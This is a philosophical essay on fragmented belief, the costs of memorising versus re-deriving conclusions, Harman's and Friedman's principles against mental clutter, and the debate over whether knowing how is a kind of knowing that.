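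Some of these remarks are about words. A man walking around in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, so he is unsure about what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to, not about the weather. Elga and Rayo attribute this sort of ignorance to Watson.

But Schwarz understood the word "bishop", so his mistake at chess was of a different kind. Some theorists would say he gave some credence to an impossible world in which his move was safe. They could then choose numbers that give the move the highest expected utility. Schwarz finds this unhelpful because he already had the facts he needed and only failed to use them.

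His complaint that models of divided minds are too crude also applies to decision theory. In the standard theory, everything a person knows is available at once, and in a theory with fragments, the same is true of everything in the current fragment. Bjerring and Tang exploit this second assumption.

Schwarz wants a model of how people store and retrieve information and how this affects their choices. A chess player may have each fact in a form that lets her answer a question about it, but need it in another form to choose a move. She may fail because converting it is too hard or because her memory is badly indexed for choosing moves. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access.

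Such a model would help decision theory by predicting where a person will get stuck. If we knew that a player could combine about three facts in the time she had, we could say in advance which threats she would miss and how much extra time would be worth to her. But Schwarz, like Elga and Rayo, would prefer to avoid assumptions about the details of the mind, such as that it stores sentences. He isn't sure this is possible, because the facts about what people can retrieve may be too untidy for any simple general description.

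### Is it irrational to ignore another row?

The quiz contestant chooses correctly in both of her rows, but she would do better if she used the word "dreamt" in both. It is not obvious whether her failure to do so is irrational or just unlucky.

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, gives a more troubling example. He has promised to pick up his children from school, but he doesn't think of the promise and keeps writing. Given the information he is using, writing has the highest expected utility, so he is choosing correctly by Elga and Rayo's rule. But he ought to be using the information about his promise. The same problem arises with values. Someone who eats a cake while thinking only of how delicious it is may choose well by the values active at that moment, although she also cares about her health and should have taken it into account.

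Elga and Rayo's simple model of logical reasoning does connect the rows, so whatever Watson works out in one situation immediately becomes available in all of them. Egan considers this far too demanding, because Watson can refuse the bet as long as the row he is using improves, even if the others don't. Egan suggests that we could instead give people more credit the more widely they spread what they have worked out across the rows. Elga and Rayo say that a more general model would probably not update every row.

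But if rows stay separate, someone can exploit the difference between them. Suppose a dealer offers the contestant a ticket that pays £10 if an English word ends in "mt". While she has "dreamt" in mind, the ticket is worth £9.50 to her, so she buys it for £9. An hour later she no longer has the word in mind and the ticket is worth 50p to her, so she sells it back for £1. Each trade is right according to the row she is in, but together they guarantee her a loss of £8.

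The guaranteed loss here seems to be a sign of a bad memory, though decision theorists often treat such a loss as a sign of irrationality. A woman who sells an old painting cheaply because she has forgotten who painted it also loses money, and we would feel sorry for her but not call her unreasonable.

We can't avoid such losses by requiring people to use everything in their tables all the time, because that would again require them to be logically omniscient. A competent person has each obvious step in some row, so if she pooled all her rows, she would also have every conclusion that obvious steps could lead to. Frege, for example, would have had to see the contradiction in his system before Russell wrote to him.

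Elga and Rayo take a position between these extremes. They hold that rationality requires ordinary people to be logically competent and often to think in ways that bring their information together, but does not require them to bring all of it together. Their rule for choosing what to think about explains why. Suppose the information a father is using at his desk gives him a credence of 0.05 that he has forgotten something important this afternoon. Missing it would lower his utility by 100, and checking his calendar would lower it by 1. Checking avoids an expected loss of 5, so he should check. If he doesn't, he is choosing badly given the information he is using at his desk, and we don't need to appeal to any other information he has to say so.

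But suppose he has no such suspicion and his credence is only 0.005. Checking would then save him 0.5 on average, which is less than he would lose by checking. He is right to go on writing, judged by the row he is in, even though his children are still waiting at the school gate. To say that he has done something wrong, we have to criticise him for being in that row at all.

This seems fair to him but not to the contestant, who never agreed to remember words by their endings. He promised to be at the school, and a person who makes a promise takes on some responsibility for remembering it. Whether this makes him irrational or only careless depends partly on how we use those words. He may also have made his mistake at breakfast, when he made the promise. He had all the information he needed then to see that he might forget, and he could have set an alarm in ten seconds.

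## When should an agent store a conclusion instead of working it out again?

The father who sets an alarm at breakfast spends ten seconds so that he doesn't have to rely on remembering his promise in the afternoon. Someone who has just reached a conclusion by reasoning faces a similar choice. She can make an effort to memorise it now, or work it out again if she ever needs it.

### Harman on clutter

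Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that modus ponens, a rule about what follows from what, is not a rule about what to believe. Suppose a woman believes that her kitchen clock is right, and that if it is right, it is three in the morning. It follows that it is three in the morning, but the sun is shining through the window, so she should stop trusting the clock.

Harman adds that there is often no point in accepting a conclusion even when nothing is wrong with it. "The mind is finite," he writes, and someone who filled her memory with as many consequences of her beliefs as she could would waste her time and leave no room for anything else. He made this a principle in his 1986 book *Change in View*, writing that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities."

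The warning applies only to explicit beliefs. Harman thinks that sums such as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, which most people believe only implicitly, don't clutter the mind.

Stalnaker replied that the principle presupposes the sentence storage model, in which believing something means keeping a sentence in memory, so each further belief takes up room. But a person doesn't have to store an obvious consequence to use it, since she can infer it when she needs it. The principle is therefore advice about what to store, and it gives her no reason not to believe the consequence.

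Harman can accept much of this, since he exempts implicit beliefs. But he takes the principles of inference to be about changes in explicit beliefs, whereas Stalnaker thinks a theory of belief should be about the information a person can use. The even numbers show how much a person's explicit beliefs can differ from the information she can use. A woman who knows the rule about last digits can tell that any of the 450 million even nine-digit numbers is even. She has an excellent reason not to memorise these facts, since at thirty seconds each it would take her more than 400 years, but this gives her no reason to give up the rule.

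Harman also argues that people can't generally reason with probabilities, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no questions, for example, have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and in the worst case a person would need a separate probability for each. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, describes the general pattern of argument: one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one.

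This kind of argument works best when one of the methods is unworkable. Most people could either memorise the answer to 17 × 6 or work it out each time, so they have to choose by comparing the effort each method takes.

### How many uses make storing worthwhile?

Suppose it costs a person *s* to store a conclusion, *r* to retrieve it each time, and *d* to derive it each time. If she uses it *n* times, storing it costs her *s* + *nr* in total, and deriving it afresh each time costs *nd*. Storing is cheaper when *s* + *nr* < *nd*. As long as retrieving is quicker than deriving, this means that

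*n* > *s* / (*d* − *r*).

Suppose an agent needs 30 seconds to memorise a conclusion, 1 second to recall it and 4 seconds to work it out. Each use of the stored answer saves 3 seconds, so memorising it saves time overall only if she uses it more than ten times.

| Number of uses | Total cost if she stores it | Total cost if she derives it each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
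| 11 | 41 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 50 | 80 seconds | 200 seconds |

Storing a conclusion is never worthwhile if deriving it is as quick as recalling it. For example, glancing at the final 6 of 232,345,456 takes about as long as remembering a fact about the number. Finding the prime factors of 75,563 takes much longer than recalling them. If finding them takes four minutes and the other figures stay the same, recalling them the next time they are needed saves 239 seconds. Someone who has just found them should therefore memorise them if she thinks the chance of needing them again is better than about one in eight.

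The quantities *s*, *r* and *d* can measure how much the agent's time is worth at the moment it is spent, rather than the number of seconds, and sometimes they should. For example, a pilot may spend half an hour memorising the drill for an engine fire and never have one. Counted in seconds, her expected saving is probably tiny. But a few seconds in a burning aircraft matter far more to her than half an hour in a classroom.

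### Reusing old computations

Solving a single problem can require the same answer many times. Suppose someone wants to know how many ways she can climb ten stairs taking one or two at a time. Her last move is either a single step from the ninth stair or a double step from the eighth, so the answer is the number of ways to reach the ninth plus the number of ways to reach the eighth. She can find each of those numbers the same way, down to the first stair (one way) and the second (two ways).

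If she keeps no results, she will do 54 additions to get the answer, 89, and will work out the number for the third stair 21 times. If she keeps each result, she needs only 8 additions. With thirty stairs, keeping results reduces the number of additions from 832,039 to 28.

Computer scientists call storing a result for reuse *memoization*. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, argue that human memory also lets people reuse past computations. They say that most everyday computations are very demanding, and that people manage them by using limited resources efficiently. They review behavioural and neural evidence that people reuse earlier results, drawing on research that includes studies of mental arithmetic, mental imagery and planning.

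Logan's alphabet experiments fit this description, but they don't show that anyone weighed storing an answer against working it out again. On his account, each solution leaves a trace anyway, so storing it takes almost no extra effort, and a person comes to remember the answers she needs most often. A memory that works like this could follow the inequality fairly well without the person ever deciding what to keep.

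### Should interests decide what we believe?

How often someone will use a conclusion depends largely on what she cares about. A gardener has many uses for the date of the last frost, but a neighbour without a garden may have none. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Junk Beliefs* (2018) that such interests affect what people are permitted to believe, not just what they should bother to memorise.

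*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) sets out Friedman's principle and argues against it. A question is *junk* for a person at a given time if having a belief about it would serve none of the person's interests. According to the principle, people must not believe an answer to a question that is junk for them, however good their evidence is. Friedman concludes that "evidence alone doesn't demand belief" and can't even permit it.

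Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply with an example. You have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains, your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in your neighbour's umbrella, but somebody mentions your neighbour, the question crosses your mind, and you see at once that the answer is yes. Under Friedman's principle you should not accept this conclusion, but it is hard to believe that accepting it is wrong.

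A defender of the principle could say that merely asking yourself a question gives you an interest in the answer, so the answer isn't junk. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues point out that this makes the principle harmless, since practical concerns could then never forbid you to answer a question you had considered. They don't insist that it misuses the word "interest".

They suggest that if there is a rule against clutter, it is that people ought not to *ask* junk questions. One of Friedman's own examples supports this. Someone with limited time to count the windows of the Chrysler Building starts forming opinions about the people going in and out of Grand Central Station. She seems to be doing something wrong, but before she can conclude that more people are coming out than going in, she has to ask the question and watch the entrance. By then she has lost count of the windows, and forming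 the belief may take no further effort.

The break-even inequality supports this diagnosis. Working out an answer that has no use takes effort *d* and saves none, so it makes sense to discourage people from starting. Once they have the answer, accepting it takes no further effort. Memorising it would, but you can accept an answer without memorising it. For example, you can conclude on the bus that your neighbour will take an umbrella and forget that conclusion before you get off.

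Friedman's principle would be too strict even if, as she might reply, it covers only lasting beliefs and not a passing thought about an umbrella. It would then be about what to keep in memory, which is how Stalnaker understood Harman's principle. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues describe someone who still remembers that one burner ran hot on a stove she no longer owns. The fact is useless to her now, but nobody would criticise her for remembering it, and some people might admire her memory. They also imagine someone who has to read a book of bird trivia closely because it contains hidden directions to a sum of money. She will learn facts about birds whether she wants to or not, and she does nothing wrong by remembering them.

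In both cases, refusing to store the fact no longer saves the person any effort. The owner of the stove learned about the burner when it mattered, and the treasure hunter had to read the book anyway. Their interests give them a reason not to put effort into memorising useless things, but that is not a reason to reject what the evidence supports.

### When the store gets crowded

A useless fact may still be a burden after a person has learned it, if it interferes with their use of other facts. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues note that storage space may not be scarce enough to worry about, and that a more pressing concern is how quickly and accurately people can think. They also mention that the philosopher Igor Douven doubts whether extra beliefs are a burden at all.

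In the inequality, *r* is fixed, but searching a larger store can take longer. Parikh made this point about the bookshop, where printing a book may be quicker than finding it on crowded shelves. Suppose a person checks ten stored items a second in no particular order. On average, she needs about one second to find the item she wants among 20, and about four seconds among 80. If she can derive the answer in four seconds, storing it among 80 items saves no time, however often she uses it.

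In a store like this, each new item, even the fact about the old stove, also slows every later search for the others by a twentieth of a second on average. If she makes a hundred searches a day, a fact she never uses adds five seconds a day, and in less than a week it will have taken up more time than the thirty seconds she spent memorising it.

A well-ordered store avoids most of this extra searching. If she can search by repeated halving, as with a phone book, she needs at most seven looks for 80 items and eight for 160. Human memory seems to fall somewhere in between. People in Anderson's experiment took longer to recognise a fact about the lawyer when they had learned more facts about him, but learning French doesn't make people slower to recall their own names.

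In *Rationality and the structure of human memory*, Cherniak (1983) complains that philosophers tacitly assume a highly idealised memory. He sketches a more realistic one with two or more separate parts, and argues that we can't properly judge whether someone acts rationally without a theory of how her memory works and what trade-offs she faces in managing it. He particularly emphasises the division of beliefs into compartments.

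Compartments make searches shorter at the risk of missing things. If the person with 80 items sorts them into eight groups of ten, she can search the right group in about half a second, but if she looks in the wrong group, she won't find the item. Judging her only by these mistakes would overlook the time she saves, since searching all 80 items every time would take eight times as long.

How easily someone finds an item also depends on what she can look it up by. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) contrast two kinds of memory model. In the classical kind, a cue brings back the stored patterns that resemble it, so a single representation has to serve both storage and retrieval, although these make different demands. A *key-value* memory uses a separate representation for each. The "value" is the stored content, and the "key" is what a search looks for. A crossword enthusiast with this kind of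 memory could give the word "dreamt" an extra key for its last two letters without changing anything else about how she stored it. She would recall the word faster when solving a crossword, but she would have one more key to maintain.

### When the premises change

A stored conclusion can also go out of date. Suppose a woman's train arrives at 10:14 and the last bus leaves the station at 10:25. She works out that she has eleven minutes to change and memorises that. Then the railway company moves the train's arrival to 10:22, and she reads the notice and remembers the new time. If she works out the connection again, she will see that she has only three minutes, but if she relies on the stored answer, she will stop to buy a coffee and miss the bus.

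We can add this risk to the inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is out of date on any given occasion, and *e* the average cost of acting on an outdated answer. Each retrieval then really costs *r* + *qe*, and storing pays only if

*n* > *s* / (*d* − *r* − *qe*).

Suppose the earlier figures still hold and she loses a minute to each mistake. If the stored answer is wrong one time in thirty, mistakes add an average of 2 seconds to each retrieval, and she has to use the answer more than thirty times, rather than more than ten, before storing it saves time. If it is wrong one time in twenty, they add 3 seconds, and storing it never saves time.

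It makes sense for children to memorise multiplication tables partly because they will use 7 × 8 = 56 hundreds of times and the answer will never change. A train connection may be just as tedious to work out, but it depends on two timetables that other people can alter.

The woman could check the premises each time she recalls the conclusion, but that would take about as long as working it out again. Or she could remember what the conclusion depends on, so that she knows to correct it when an arrival time changes. She would then have more to store, and more to do whenever a premise changes. If she has memorised ten different connections from the 10:14 and the railway company changes its arrival time, she has to correct all ten answers as well as the arrival time, which is all she would have to correct if she had memorised only the timetables.

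## Is knowing how a matter of having information ready for action?

Philosophers distinguish *knowledge-how*, which is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, swim or play the piano, from *knowledge-that*, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy. Someone who has memorised a train connection can tell another passenger what it is, but a cyclist who takes every bend safely may be unable to tell anyone how she does it, and will probably get it wrong if she tries.

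*Intellectualism* is the view that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Stanley (2011) defends it in *Know How*, writing that when you learned how to swim, you learned some facts about swimming, and that you know how to swim solely because you know those facts. Anti-intellectualists reply that a person could know every fact in a swimming manual and still be unable to swim.

The most influential anti-intellectualist was the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress.

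### Ryle's regress

Philosophers disagree about exactly how Ryle's argument goes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives several versions. The simplest, applied to a cyclist who turns right, is as follows.

1. When the cyclist turns right, she uses her knowledge of how to turn right.
2. If intellectualism is true, that knowledge is knowledge of some fact about turning.
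3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must first consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is also something she does, so she uses her knowledge of how to consider it.
5. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of a second fact.
6. She must first consider the second fact, which requires her to know and consider a third, and so on without end.

A cyclist would have to consider infinitely many facts before she touched the handlebars. Cyclists do turn corners, so at least one of the assumptions is false, and Ryle rejected intellectualism.

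Intellectualists reject the third step instead. In 1975 Carl Ginet gave the example of someone leaving a room who knows that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing. The person acts on this knowledge automatically, without putting it into words or thinking about it.

The fourth step is also doubtful. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips over a rug does not. So people use knowledge-how only when they act intentionally, but they often consider facts without intending to. A driver who brakes because the light is red doesn't first set out to think about the light. The philosopher Alva Noë finds this way of stopping the regress unsatisfying in *Against Intellectualism*, and suggests that the driver may unconsciously intend to think about the light. But nobody has given a good reason to believe that this happens every time someone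 acts on what she knows.

Ryle may not have disagreed with Ginet about the door. Miranda Medina (2020), in *Rethinking Knowledge-That and Knowledge-How*, argues that Ryle and his critics both deny that people must consider a fact before using it. If so, Ryle's regress argument refutes a view about how people use facts, and an intellectualist can reject that view too.

### Does using a fact mean looking it up?

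The third step is tempting if knowing a fact is like having a manual on a shelf, because the cyclist would then have to find the right page before she could turn. The sentence storage model makes it natural to think of all factual knowledge this way.

Stanley thinks this picture mistakenly assumes that factual knowledge is "inherently contemplative", which is why people are surprised that it could produce a skilled turn. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that knowledge can guide action directly, just as it guides reasoning, without anyone having to activate it.

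Robert Stalnaker treats a belief as information that is available to guide what a person does. Drawing on his 2012 comments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that intellectualism about knowledge-how may be best understood as a form of anti-intellectualism about knowledge and belief. On Stalnaker's approach, intellectualists should claim that knowing a fact is more like being able to ride a bicycle than we thought, although they seem to be claiming that riding is more like reciting a fact.

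Someone who prefers the manual can also escape the regress. Finding a stored sentence takes a search, which can fail, but the person need not know how to search, just as her stomach digests lunch without her knowing how to digest. The regress stops if some process finds the sentence and acts on it without reading further instructions. Dennett's pocket calculator, with its tacit arithmetic, shows that a machine can work like this.

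So the regress does show that not everything behind an action can be something the agent looks up. Ryle made the same point with an argument he adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the match is off", but doesn't see that the match is off. The teacher therefore tells him that if both of those sentences are true, the match is off. He adds this to his store and still draws no conclusion. Adding a fourth sentence, that if the first three are true then the match is off, wouldn't help him either.

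Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in a certain way, not having an extra piece of information. Stanley replies that a student who accepts the premises but doesn't draw the conclusion doesn't understand the word "if", since anyone who understood it would be disposed to draw the conclusion. On both views, the student needs to be ready to use the sentences he already has, and giving him another sentence won't make him ready.

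Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 with a different kind of example. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot as she reverses does something intelligent, even if she never decided to remember. She knows many facts about driving and has used the right one at the right moment. An anti-intellectualist can say that picking the right fact is itself a skill, and that if this skill consisted of knowing further facts, the driver would have to pick the right one of those too.

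This problem is serious if we describe the driver only by listing the facts she knows, but less so if we also describe when each fact is available to her. On the second description, the fact about blind spots is available when she reverses, and this is part of how she has the information, so she doesn't need to store another fact about when to use it.

### An answer to the question "How?"

Stanley and Timothy Williamson had renewed interest in intellectualism with a 2001 paper. They started from the way English speakers report what people know. If Hannah knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows an answer to the question "Where could I find an Italian newspaper?", and that answer is a fact. By the same reasoning, if she knows how to ride a bicycle, she knows an answer to the question "How could I ride a bicycle?" She needs only one answer, just as someone with one recipe for pasta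 knows how to make pasta.

Other languages complicate the argument. French speakers say that Marie *sait nager*, literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a verb for this sort of knowledge that never introduces a question or a "that" clause. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, replies that a correct translation is true in the same circumstances as the original, so if the English sentence is true only when Marie knows an answer to a question, the same holds for its Russian translation. But this reply assumes that the analysis is right about English, which some linguists and philosophers dispute.

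Pavese thinks intentional action provides a better case for intellectualism. People on both sides accept that someone who knows how to do a thing can do it intentionally, and many philosophers hold that doing it intentionally requires a belief about how to do it. In one example, Miriam has been blind from birth and is brilliant with numbers. She has never heard of chess, but she learns two sets of algebraic rules. When she gains her sight and sees a chessboard, she works out how to apply both sets to the pieces. One set gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen have swapped roles. She can follow either set, but she doesn't know which one is chess. Until somebody tells her that fact, she can't set out to play chess and doesn't know how to play it.

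Miriam's example suggests that knowing how to do something requires knowing some facts, but not that knowing them is enough. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes the instructor and now knows an answer to the question "How could I swim?", but she might still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

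Stanley and Williamson therefore add a condition. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some suitable way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of that way under a *practical mode of presentation*.

### What is a practical mode of presentation?

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, and it can affect what a person does. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a man in a supermarket leaves a trail of sugar from a leaking bag in his trolley. He knows that the shopper with the leaking bag is making a mess, but he doesn't realise that he is that shopper. Once he thinks of the culprit as himself, he will stop and see to the bag. Stanley and Williamson suppose that a beginner and a competent swimmer can differ similarly. Both know that a particular way of swimming is one they could use, but only the competent swimmer thinks of it practically.

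Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, complains that nobody has made clear what this means. The supermarket shopper needs only to think of the culprit differently. But suppose that Joe can wiggle his ears and Fred can't, and a reliable source shows them both a way they could do it. It is hard to believe that Fred would succeed just by thinking of the same method a little differently.

Stanley and Williamson say that thinking of something practically involves "certain complex dispositions", but they don't say which. The obvious candidate is a disposition to wiggle one's ears when one wants to, but that looks like the ability to wiggle them, and Stanley and Williamson deny that people need the ability to do something to know how to do it. Glick can't find any other disposition that separates Joe from Fred.

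A pianist playing a hard passage can think of the movements of her fingers as *these* movements, in a way that a listener can't. But perhaps she can think of them this way only because she already knows how to make them. If so, this way of thinking results from her knowledge-how, and her knowledge-how can't consist in it.

Glick makes up a parallel theory about knowing people to show how easy it is to invent such conditions. On this theory, knowing George Bush is just knowing that he exists, under an "acquaintance-based mode of presentation" available only to people who have met him or had similar contact with him. This would convince nobody, because the new phrase merely labels the difference the theory was supposed to explain.

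In *Practical Senses*, Pavese tries to explain what a practical mode of presentation is by modeling it on the meanings that computer scientists assign to programs when they describe them by the operations a machine carries out. Suppose a machine can add but can't multiply. It can't follow the instruction "Multiply 6 by 4", but it can follow "Start at 0 and add 6 four times", which takes it through 6, 12 and 18 to 24. Both instructions pick out the same number, just as "5" and "the fifth root of 3,125" do, but only the addition instruction breaks the task into steps that this machine can perform.

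On this account, a swimmer thinks of swimming practically if she represents it through instructions she can carry out, down to the smallest movements. A beginner watching from the poolside represents the same strokes as "what that person is doing", which isn't an instruction she can carry out. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that such instructions can combine, which helps explain how complex skills develop from simpler ones.

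This answers the complaint that practical modes are obscure, but it implies that knowledge-how requires ability after all, since anyone who can carry out all the steps and combine them can perform the task. Pavese and some other recent intellectualists accept this. Glick agrees that accepting it would solve several of their problems, but asks how much it concedes to anti-intellectualists.

The account also leaves open how someone knows how to perform the most basic actions. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes someone with her finger on a doorbell. She knows that she can ring it by pressing it, and that she can press it by pushing her finger forward. But she doesn't seem to push her finger forward by any further method, so it is unclear what fact she could know about how to do it. An anti-intellectualist can say that in this case, at least, she simply has an ability.

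### Ready for tying but not for telling

Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowledge-that and knowledge-how might lie in which actions the information is available for. Someone can have information ready for one sort of action, such as answering a question, but not for another, such as riding. Their access tables suit this idea well. They also mention Dylan Bianchi's unpublished 2014 manuscript, *Know how: Information you can use*, which takes a similar approach.

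They don't claim this settles whether intellectualism is true. An intellectualist could adopt it as an account of practical modes of presentation. Hannah would then think practically of a way of riding if she had the information about it available for riding. Ryle's followers could adopt it too, and say they had this availability in mind when they distinguished knowing how from knowing that.

The idea that knowing how is having information ready for action explains why telling someone how to do something often doesn't teach them to do it. John can learn that Turin is in northern Italy just by hearing it from Mark. But if Mark tells him how to swim, John can repeat what he heard or write it down but can't use it in the water, because he has the information ready for talking but not for swimming.

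Tying shoelaces is an everyday example of the reverse. Elga and Rayo ask whether you usually loop the cord around your right thumb when you tie your shoes. Many people who tie their shoes every morning can't say without tying a shoe, or imagining tying one, and noticing what the thumb does. Elga and Rayo suggest that people hold this information as part of a sequence of movements and can retrieve it only by running through the sequence, so it is available for tying shoes but not for answering the question.

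When such a person only imagines tying the shoe, she can't watch her thumb move, so her answer has to come from something she already had, even if it wasn't a sentence. This counts against a sceptic who might say that she simply observes her own thumb, as she might observe a stranger's, and had no information about it until she looked.

Countersteering is a more striking example because cyclists usually believe the opposite of what they do. To turn right, a rider typically starts by steering left. She has to lean right in the bend, or she will topple outwards. If she steered right while upright, the wheels would move right underneath her while her body carried straight on, and she would fall to the left. Steering briefly left moves the wheels out to that side, so that she leans right. She then steers right and follows the bend.

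All competent cyclists do this, but few can explain it, and Elga and Rayo report that most will say the opposite if asked. These cyclists therefore have conflicting information, like the witness who picks out bearded men but helps to draw a beardless one. A cyclist can use the information that a right turn begins with steering left when she rides, but when she gives a lesson she uses the false information that it begins with steering right. A physicist who has never been on a bicycle may be able to use the correct information in a lecture but not when riding.

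Ball players seem to be divided in the same way. To catch a ball, they repeatedly shift their gaze ahead to where it is about to be, but they believe they are watching it the whole time. Some philosophers conclude that the players know how to catch without having the right belief about how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a reply that intellectualists could make, based on Stalnaker's account of belief. If a player regularly and intentionally catches balls by a certain method, she is disposed to act as if that method works. On Stalnaker's account, this disposition is enough for her to believe that it works, whatever she says.

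One could object to both examples that a cyclist might steer well without having any information about steering, just as a kite flies well without having any about aerodynamics. An example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley helps to show the difference between doing something reliably and knowing how to do it. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and he can't bear the tapping. She annoys him every time, but few people would say that she knows how to annoy him.

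Susie acts, in one respect, like someone with the information that tapping annoys Joe. But her tapping doesn't depend on what she wants. If she wanted a cigarette and wanted to spare Joe's nerves, she would still tap. The cyclist's steering does depend on what she wants, since she steers left first to go right, right first to go left, and does neither to go straight on. Elga and Rayo intend their tables to predict the behaviour of agents who use information to further their goals. By that standard, the cyclist has information about steering, while Susie has none about tapping and the kite has none at all.

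### A card and a slot

The patient D.F. could act on visual information that she couldn't report. Brain damage had left her with visual agnosia, an inability to recognise the shapes of things in front of her. The psychologist David Milner and his colleagues described her in 1991, and Elga and Rayo use her as an example.

In one task, D.F. faced a slot that could be set at various angles. She was very poor at describing the angle and at showing it with her hand, so her trouble wasn't just with finding words. But Milner and Mel Goodale report that when she reached out to post a card through the slot, she turned the card correctly and posted it "without error".

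Similarly, she couldn't say how wide a rectangular block was or show its width with her fingers, but when she went to pick it up, she opened her finger and thumb by the right amount before she touched it. So she can't have been adjusting her grip by feeling the sides.

Elga and Rayo describe her as having the information that the slot is diagonal for the purpose of posting the card, but not for the purpose of indicating the angle. Her difficulty differs from Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name because it depends on how she gives her answer, not on which question she hears. Both tasks require her to turn a card to match the slot, but she succeeds only when she is trying to put the card in.

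"Without error" may be an overstatement, and later researchers have disputed how much of D.F.'s ability to act was spared. Elga and Rayo's description doesn't require her performance to be perfect. If she posted the card only roughly at the right angle, she would have less precise information for posting, but might still have more than she had for reporting. If careful tests found her equally poor at both, she would no longer be an example of the difference. The shoelace and bicycle examples would be unaffected, since people can easily check those for themselves.

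Another proposal is that D.F. has a different kind of information when she posts the card. According to *Information-How*, descriptive information is about objects and events, while prescriptive information specifies which actions would achieve a result. On this view, D.F. might have the prescription "Turn the wrist this far" without the description "The slot is diagonal".

An experimenter could compare the two proposals by varying the starting position of D.F.'s hand. The slot would stay at the same angle, but each starting position would require a different turn of the wrist. If she posted the card correctly from all of them, a single piece of information about the slot would be enough to predict every success. A theorist who preferred prescriptions would need either a separate prescription for each starting position or a general rule for producing them. That rule would have to take the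 slot's angle into account, so it would be hard to deny that D.F. had information about the angle.

### The ski instructor

Stanley and Williamson claim that knowing how to do something doesn't require being able to do it. Their example is a ski instructor who knows how to perform a certain stunt, and perhaps teaches it very well, but can't perform it himself.

Anti-intellectualists reply that "He knows how to do the stunt" can mean that the instructor knows how one does it, which is true, or that he knows how to do it himself, which they think is false. By contrast, they say that a pianist who has lost her arms in an accident still knows how to play and still has the general ability, but her present circumstances prevent her from using it.

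Intellectualists can accept that the sentence has two meanings. They have always been interested in knowing how to do something oneself, and those who now think this knowledge requires ability can agree that the instructor lacks the knowledge. Those who follow Stanley and Williamson more closely will say that he has the knowledge and lacks only the physical ability.

The availability account can describe what the instructor has, whichever of these answers is right. His information about the stunt is ready for explaining it, planning a lesson and seeing what a pupil did wrong in the air. Whether it is also ready for performing the stunt depends on why he can't do it. Suppose he used to do it every week and has broken his leg. When the leg heals, he will be able to do the stunt again with little or no teaching, so it seems that he had the information ready all along and lacked only a working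 leg. But if he has never done it, a champion's body might not help, because he would still have to learn how to use what he tells his pupils.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes knowledge-how as "the cognitive component of the ability", a phrase that helps with the case of the injured instructor. To act successfully, a person also needs the physical means, the opportunity and the motivation, and she can lack any of these without lacking the knowledge. Even with all of them, she may often fail. A basketball player can know how to shoot from long range and still miss more often than she scores.

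Glick describes a harder case of this kind. A frail woman in her eighties was once a ski jumper who could do triple backflips, and she has forgotten nothing. A man of the same age has read everything about ski jumping but has never put on skis. Neither can do a backflip now, and both know many facts about it. If she still knows how to do one and he never did, they should differ in some way today, not just in what they did sixty years ago, but Glick can't see what the difference would be.

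The shoelace example suggests a present difference in how the two can get at information about the jump. Asked which shoulder drops first at take-off, the woman may imagine doing the jump and find the answer that way, while the man has to remember whether he read it in a book. She could also answer questions that no book covers. This difference wouldn't depend on either of them actually jumping. It isn't a complete answer to Glick, though. If the woman lost the power to imagine the jump, some people would still want to say that she knew how to do it, and they could point only to what she would do if she were young again.

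### Getting better without learning a fact

Skill often improves with practice even when a person seems to learn nothing new about what she is doing. The most famous case is H.M. Surgeons removed parts of his brain, including the hippocampus on both sides, to relieve severe epilepsy, and afterwards he couldn't form new memories of facts or events.

In an experiment that the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962, H.M. traced the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror. This is awkward at first because the mirror reverses some of the hand's movements. H.M. improved over ten trials. Since he couldn't store new facts about the task, anti-intellectualists argue that his improvement must have depended on a separate system in the brain. If knowledge-how belongs to that system and knowledge of facts to another, knowledge-how can't be a kind of factual knowledge.

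Intellectualists point out that H.M. had to be told what the task was each time before he could perform it, so his skill relied partly on facts he could state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Pavese and to Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. The reply explains why he needed help to begin, but not why he improved. If the instructions were the same each time, they can't account for a difference between an early trial and a late one.

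On the availability account, H.M. learned how the movements of his hand matched what he saw in the mirror, but he could use this information only when tracing, not when speaking. The claim that he improved without gaining any information assumes that all information is available for speaking, and the cyclists give us reason to doubt that.

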